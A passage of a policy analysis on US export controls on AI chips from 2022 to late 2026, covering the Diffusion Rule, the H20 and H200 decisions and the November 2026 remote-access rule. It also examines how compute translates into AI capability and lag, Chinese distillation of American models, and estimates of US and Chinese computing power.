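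In the same document, the bureau said it had not given industry more warning in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. They still had about a year to stockpile two AI chips, the A800 and H800.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country. The United States could claim authority over chips made in Taiwan under its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

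Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, describes rules meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to supply chips and models to countries that accept security conditions. Eighteen close allies got broad exceptions, while China and other embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. Most of the world fell in between, and a typical country in this group was limited to importing about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

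According to BIS guidance, chips that a company imported under an ordinary licence counted against the total allowed for the destination country. A company that passed a security review and became a "validated end user" got its own allocation, and its imports stopped counting against the country's. Small orders needed no licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient each year, which is about 1,700 H100s.

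According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the rule also covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose developers kept the weights private. Weights are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on their own machines.

The Diffusion Rule covered countries like Portugal and India because it aimed to decide where in the world companies could build the biggest AI data centres, as well as to deny China the chips. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this might backfire, because countries left short of American chips could turn to an alternative built around Chinese technology and openly published models. A common reply was that few countries would notice, since most data-centre capacity was already in the United States and its close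 allies. CSIS thought this greatly understated the harm to countries such as Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write another, so nobody found out who was right. It left the text in the regulations for 18 months, which caused trouble later.

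### The H20 reversals

The administration changed its mind about the H20 twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer there. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so officials were now limiting both of the properties that TPP leaves out. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

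In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Neither the chip nor the risk that officials cited in April had changed in those four months. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the July decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, so the control had become leverage. Officials also argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The revenue share is harder to connect with any purpose in the 2018 statute, because a payment to the Treasury does not reduce what a supercomputer can do.

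### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. Officials would review applications to sell a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip had a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

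The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is only just under the TPP limit, which was probably based on it. That limit is more than four times the 4,800 that Estevez called a floor in 2022.

An exporter has to certify a good deal in return:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
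- Total shipments to China and Macau will stay within 50 per cent of what American customers have received of the same product.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment on American soil.
- No military or blacklisted user will get the chips, or remote access to them.
- The buyer will screen its customers, and the exporter will give BIS a list of the remote users in China and seven other countries.

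The first two conditions make it pointless to design another chip solely for the Chinese market, because the quota is half of US sales and a chip with no US buyers would have a quota of zero. Officials had evidently learned from the A800, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export limits.

The cap on volume is looser than it sounds because it counts all sales since the product's launch. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, reports an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and notes that American purchases levelled off after newer chips arrived in early 2025. If 85 per cent of the two million stayed in the United States, China's quota would be 850,000. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China's chip factories could produce in 2026. Both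 figures are upper limits, and actual sales depend on the licences Washington grants and the orders Beijing allows.

BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that the buyer's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim is much weaker than Sullivan's, which would rule out a million H200s if they narrowed the US lead at all. The January standard allows them as long as the United States stays ahead, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected.

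The rule came out on 13 January (Mayer Brown 2026), and a presidential proclamation the next day put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. According to CNAS, only the H200 and the MI325X meet the technical criteria of both the rule and the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import duty on these chips because they are made in Taiwan and the testing requirement sends them through the United States on their way to China.

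This also helps explain why a Chinese company could now apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai with some hope of success, but still faced a presumption of denial for one in Malaysia. Anyone shipping the chips to China from a third country faced the same presumption. The distinction channels the permitted trade through American testing and customs, though on security grounds alone it looks backwards, since American officials can inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

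### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

By the spring of 2026 it was unclear whether that Malaysian data centre needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces the confusion to the Diffusion Rule. The 2023 controls had required a licence for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. When the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a company could argue that the requirement no longer applied.

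BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that such sales needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have been free to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, before then, but it reports that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The officials' view has some support in the January 2026 rule, which said that BIS was maintaining its presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad. That would make little sense if no licence were needed. But a policy for judging applications is not quite the same as a duty to file one, and an exporter's lawyer could have argued that the rule did not create that duty.

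### Rented computing power

A Chinese company could avoid the restrictions on chip exports by renting computing power abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A customer in Beijing could therefore legally train a model on chips in Johor that were illegal to ship to Beijing.

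The government's rule of 19 November 2026 is an attempt to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

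Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restricts remote access through the licence requirement for moving chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a parent company there. This makes rented computing a controlled end use, so BIS can largely keep its old opinion that renting is not an export, although some news reports say the rule treats remote access as one.

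The design is awkward to apply to data centres that already have their chips. A change of use after delivery can require a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main threat is to their future chip purchases, which is serious mainly for operators that expect to keep buying from Nvidia.

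The threshold applies to linked data centres together, which share work and data over a network as a single system, so operators can't avoid it simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that it also covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains through a middleman. But the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt. This exemption depends on what a tenant says it is doing, and Bucy's task force distrusted that kind of promise.

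The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The official reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Park reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centres.

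Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its rationing of chips by country and its control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rationing relied on this legal power.

### What fits under 12,000,000

At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H200s fall just under the threshold, and 758 exceed it. The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s at roughly 36,000 TPP each. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule had let a single customer in most countries buy each year without a licence.

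Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the cluster's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second, which adds up to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, and reported using 2.79 million chip-hours. A cluster of 757 H200s would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to match that. So a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to repeat one of the best Chinese training runs of 2024, and the data centre would not need a licence under this part of the rule. The same cluster would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

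These sums leave out experiments and failed runs, which can use more computing power than the final training. They are also based on a company renting from only one operator, but a company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the threshold at every site. Training one large model that way would be very difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly. Inference is easier to split up, since each user's question can go to a different building. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training abroad much more than inference abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect Chinese labs to respond by training at home and running their models overseas.

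### Access to finished models

A Chinese company that can't get the chips might still use an American model. There is no longer a specific licence requirement for sending the weights of the strongest private models abroad, because the Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone, but developers still have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights.

Wiley Rein notes that BIS has long held that no export occurs when a foreign customer uses software on an American server, provided the customer can't download it and receives no code or controlled technology. This largely leaves AI companies to decide who can use their models over the internet. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, which is much the same ownership test that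 BIS uses for chips. A company's terms of service are weaker than a licence requirement, and under either one a customer can use an intermediary to hide its identity.

### After 19 November

The first effects of the November rule appeared before any of its deadlines. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites Korean press reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. According to the article, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and some of the delayed business may resume once licences arrive.

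Shipments already on their way have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get their licences. The threshold of 12,000,000 may change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and Morrison Foerster advises companies to challenge both the threshold and the way the rule adds up linked sites.

One gap in the rules is that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The chips never leave the country, so a rule that depends on moving them across or within foreign borders does not apply. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation from Congress and name that bill along with the MATCH Act, which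 would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

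## How computing power becomes AI capability

Export controls on chips depend on the assumption that a developer with less compute will build weaker AI. This is broadly true, and researchers have measured part of the relationship quite precisely. But developers need compute to train models, to run the experiments that improve them, and to run the finished models, and a shortage harms each of these differently.

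### Training larger models

A short formula gives the approximate amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations per parameter.

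DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, that training would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported would have supplied 9.9 × 10^24 operations at the chips' top 16-bit speed. The chips seem to have achieved about a third of that, which is plausible for a run of this size.

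Scaling laws describe what a developer gets in return for more training compute. A common form is:

error = floor + a / C^b

Here C is training compute, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers find the floor, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. In 2020 OpenAI researchers fitted a version without the floor and estimated b at about 0.05 for language models, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 per cent.

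A small drop in error can bring a large gain in what a model can do. Dario Amodei, who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, illustrated this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. If a model that cost $1 million to train solved 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. On those invented numbers, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 20 points behind, which is a serious handicap, but its model still solves at least half as many tasks as the leader's.

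Scaling laws are less useful for predicting which tasks a new model will be able to do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, such as prediction error, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear rather suddenly. The paper also points out that large training runs require talented engineers, so a country with plenty of chips could still fail to build a strong model.

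Since 2024, developers have added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This stage requires a lot of inference (running the model), so chips that are better suited to inference, like Nvidia's H20, have become more useful for training. Amodei thought the United States should ban sales of the H20 to China.

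### Running experiments

Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A researcher with an idea for a better design typically trains small models with and without the change, then tries larger ones to see whether the improvement holds.

Amodei calls an idea that makes training more efficient a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a $5 million training run match what used to take $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds them, and that most are about 1.2, some are about 2, and a few are as large as 10. Small multipliers compound, so six of 1.2 together nearly triple what each chip can do.

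A company short of chips can test fewer ideas and must test them on smaller models, where the results may be misleading. Chip controls could therefore slow a rival's progress on algorithms as well as its training runs. This effect is harder to measure than the scaling law, because good ideas also depend on the researchers, and a company can learn from other people's published experiments without paying to run them.

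According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips in total. Running continuously, they would supply 438 million chip-hours a year, and the V3 run used less than 1 per cent of that. Judging DeepSeek's compute needs by the V3 run alone would therefore leave out nearly all of them.

### Putting AI agents to work

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. But an agent that writes software, tests it and fixes its mistakes may produce tokens for hours.

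The number of agents that can work at once is roughly:

agents = chips × tokens per second from each chip / tokens per second for each agent

Suppose a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and an agent needs 50 tokens a second. One chip then supports 20 agents, and 100,000 chips support two million. A rival with the same model and an eighth of the chips could run 250,000 agents all day, or two million for three hours each, in shifts.

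So a chip shortage reduces the amount of AI work a country can do more than it reduces the quality of its best model. On Amodei's illustrative scale, a model trained with an eighth of the computing power solves 18 percentage points fewer coding tasks. The same disadvantage in inference means doing only an eighth as much work. Better algorithms reduce the cost of inference too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. But if both sides have those algorithms, the side with eight times the chips still runs eight times as many agents.

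### The length of the lag

To estimate how long a follower stays behind, it helps to combine chips and algorithms into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both sides' effective compute grows g-fold every year. After t years the follower's has grown by a factor of g^t. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, which gives:

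t = ln R / ln g

If R is 8 and g is 10, the lag is 2.08 / 2.30, or 0.90 years, which is about 11 months.

The value of g is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, but it has little data on private models after early 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate that algorithms improved 1.68 times a year, and guesses that the figure had risen to about 4. His guess seems to include some gains from better hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in compute may count those gains twice.

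| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | g | Lag if R = 3 | Lag if R = 8 | Lag if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.68 times | 5.0 | 8 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 4 times | 1.68 times | 6.7 | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 10 | 6 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 4 times | 4 times | 16 | 5 months | 9 months | 13 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in R change the lag only modestly. When g is 10, doubling the leader's advantage adds only 3.6 months to the lag, and a follower that doubles its compute shortens it by the same amount. This is a reason to doubt that a slightly tighter rule will add years of delay, and to be less alarmed about smuggling.

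Faster progress shortens the lag without helping the follower compete. If g rose from 10 to 100, an eightfold disadvantage would mean a lag of about five months instead of 11, but the leader would still have eight times the effective compute and, on Amodei's scale, the same 18-point lead in coding. A report that China has moved from a year behind to six months behind could therefore mean that China is catching up, or that everyone is moving faster. If growth slows instead, the same disadvantage will mean a longer lag. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep quadrupling their compute for many more years, because they would eventually have to more than double their spending each year when it was already around $1 trillion a year.

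The least realistic assumption is that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, since export controls are meant to prevent that. Suppose that R is 8, algorithms improve fourfold a year for everyone, and the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year. If the follower's compute grows as fast, the follower reaches the leader's present level in nine months. If the controls completely freeze the follower's stock of chips, it can advance only through better algorithms and needs 18 months, and R rises from 8 to 32 within a year. No actual control is that tight, but the example suggests that controls have most of their effect by slowing the growth of the follower's compute.

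The formula also assumes that effective compute determines capability and that the follower has to train its own models. Neither is quite true.

### Efficiency gains for leader and follower

Pilz and colleagues describe two simultaneous effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

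One model of how investment becomes AI performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment i buys an amount of compute, f_h(i), that depends on the price of hardware, and the algorithms f_a turn that compute into performance p. Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Small laboratories could then afford to train a program that only well-funded ones could afford before, but anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a much better one.

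The largest investor reaches each new capability first. A mid-sized investor gets there later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the largest investor has moved on to more advanced capabilities. Higher spending and greater secrecy can both widen this lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, an increase few others could match. Leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023.

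Published research helps a follower more than it helps a leader who already knows the method. If an eightfold advantage consists of four times the chips and twice the efficiency, publishing all the leader's methods would cut R from 8 to 4. With g at 10, the lag would fall from 11 months to seven. Published research could not remove the remaining seven months, because they come from the leader's larger supply of chips.

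The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute now adds almost no accuracy, and everyone else has caught up. If a military or commercial task has a similar ceiling, a compute lead will protect the leader only until the follower reaches that ceiling. Pilz and colleagues think that even then the leader may benefit from running more or faster copies of its model.

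A follower may also get the leader's model instead of training its own. Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and cannot take them back. Others keep the weights private, but a government or a competitor might steal them. In either case, the compute the leader used for training no longer protects its lead, although the follower still needs chips to run the model.

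### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, which has made the most detailed complaints about Chinese firms, accepts this as legitimate but objects to competitors copying its models covertly and without permission.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its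 traffic to it within a day.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems", mainly from China, according to PC Gamer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

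In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

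Anthropic published new figures the same month, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) sets out. The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | more than 23 million | May to July |
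| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | more than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic had earlier told two senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place in July. Either Alibaba greatly increased its activity that month or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

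China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations "groundless and legally unsound". Its spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times). In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models' examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). The charge of a double standard has some force, since Anthropic itself reached a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Fortune, 2026). But it doesn't address the accusation of fraudulent accounts.

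These figures don't show how much the Chinese models improved. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total 151 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the data DeepSeek used for V3. That is far too little to replace the main stage of training, but it could still matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much less data and its quality is more important. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is therefore possible, but the public figures aren't enough to establish it.

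Where distillation works, the follower's lag depends less on R and g than on how soon the leader puts its model on sale. But a company that depends on copying will find it hard to get ahead of the model it copies, and it can't copy models that the leader keeps to itself. It also needs its own chips to train the copy and serve customers. In July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation and called for tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Export controls don't stop a customer from asking Claude questions, but they can limit the chips the customer has for training a model on the answers and running it.

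### The DeepSeek argument of January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, followed in January by R1, which used reinforcement learning to reason through problems step by step. V3 came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said that training it cost about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently.

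Amodei wrote his essay in reply to that kind of argument. He has a stake in it, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but most of his case rests on figures that a reader can check for consistency. The $6 million covered one training run and left out research and failed attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that he considered better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not the billions in many comparisons. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by then. Amodei judged V3 to be about two times worse on the scaling curve, which would lower its expected cost to about an eighth of Sonnet's. So he thought V3's low cost was roughly on trend, and the novelty was that a Chinese company had got there first.

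Amodei estimated that the major American companies had two to three times DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips. With R at 2 or 3 and g between 6.7 and 16, the formula gives a lag of three to seven months. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek was therefore about as far behind as the formula predicts from its chip count, or slightly further. This supports the link between compute and capability, but only weakly, because the chip count was uncertain.

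The Brookings argument is partly right about how the controls affected DeepSeek's engineers. Although Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for their innovations, the American limit on link speed did lead DeepSeek to write its own software. But DeepSeek published much of its work, and American companies could use it on many more chips. Efficiency gains forced by the controls therefore raise g for everyone. They would narrow the gap only if China kept the new methods to itself or extra compute stopped being useful.

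American companies clearly still found more computing power useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, when Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Amodei had predicted that several American companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and that part of his forecast was on track.

Amodei's essay is less persuasive as evidence that the controls were working. He wrote that DeepSeek had not been much more constrained than its American rivals, but also that its mixture of chips showed the controls "actually working and adapting". Both statements can be true only if most of the controls' effect was still to come. In that case, DeepSeek's success could not show whether the controls had worked. His main argument was that a company might smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands of chips but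 would struggle to hide purchases of a million.

### What later models showed

Amodei also expected fewer companies to remain at the frontier. In early 2025, reinforcement learning was so new that a small budget bought large gains, and several companies could build good reasoning models. He thought this would "rapidly cease to be true" as budgets grew.

By mid-2026 Chinese models had not obviously fallen far behind American ones. Epoch AI wrote in May that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were "not too far behind in quality". In July Moonshot's Kimi K3, also open-weight, set off new arguments in Washington. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes them as a year's worth of unresolved policy debate in one news cycle. Supporters of the controls can attribute the Chinese companies' closeness to distillation, and critics can attribute it to efficiency.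 Both can also point to chips that Chinese companies had rented abroad or bought before the bans. The models' test scores alone cannot separate these explanations.

The autumn of 2026 could have provided a better test of whether Chinese developers depend on distilling Claude. In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models kept improving at the same pace afterwards, distillation from Claude could hardly have been essential. But on 19 November the United States also restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ten days later EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, might slip from November to 2027, and that Moonshot might wait 12 months or longer between major releases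 instead of about six. If those delays happen, they will be good evidence that Chinese developers depended on either the rented chips or Claude's answers, but it will be hard to tell which.

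## How far apart the United States and China are in computing power and models

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Four months later, a US government testing centre found that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. Both figures are reasonable, but the 5 per cent share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the eight-month estimate depends heavily on three tests.

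### Chips that Chinese companies own

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' research. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

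Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, a quarter of the world's total. That puts the total at roughly 20 million, of which Chinese companies have a little over 1 million. The Chinese share has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

Comparing chips by top speed can understate or overstate China's computing power. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but by top speed those chips equal only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H20 is good at running finished models, and for that purpose the chips were equivalent to considerably more H100s. Huawei's chips may do less in practice than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does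 China Have?* also uses H100 equivalents, with a similar caveat.

A newer Epoch AI database, updated in November 2026, uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is about twice the ownership estimate, partly because it covers a different period and sorts chips by country rather than by owner. It also probably includes some smuggled chips. China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from American officials.

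An older estimate, based on a list of more than 500 AI supercomputers, puts the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Researchers compiled the list from public data covering 2019 to 2025, so it depends on what companies disclose as well as what they own. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the Chinese amounts as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

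But 15 per cent is not a lower bound on China's share, because the list misses American machines too. If the true shares were 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China, the list could still show 75 and 15 per cent if its coverage of Chinese compute were only about 1.4 times as complete as its coverage of American compute. The list is also older, and American companies have bought chips faster than Chinese companies since it was compiled.

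| Measure | United States | China | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known supercomputers, to 2025 | 75% | 15% | Undisclosed machines |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
| Customs and production records since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Chips rented abroad |

### The largest data centres

A developer can't easily train one large model on chips scattered across a country, so the size of the biggest data centers matters too. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

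Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the servers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Coloured smears on some cooling fans suggested that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded from this and other signs that three of the buildings were operating. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before that building opened.

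The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because the images don't show the chips.

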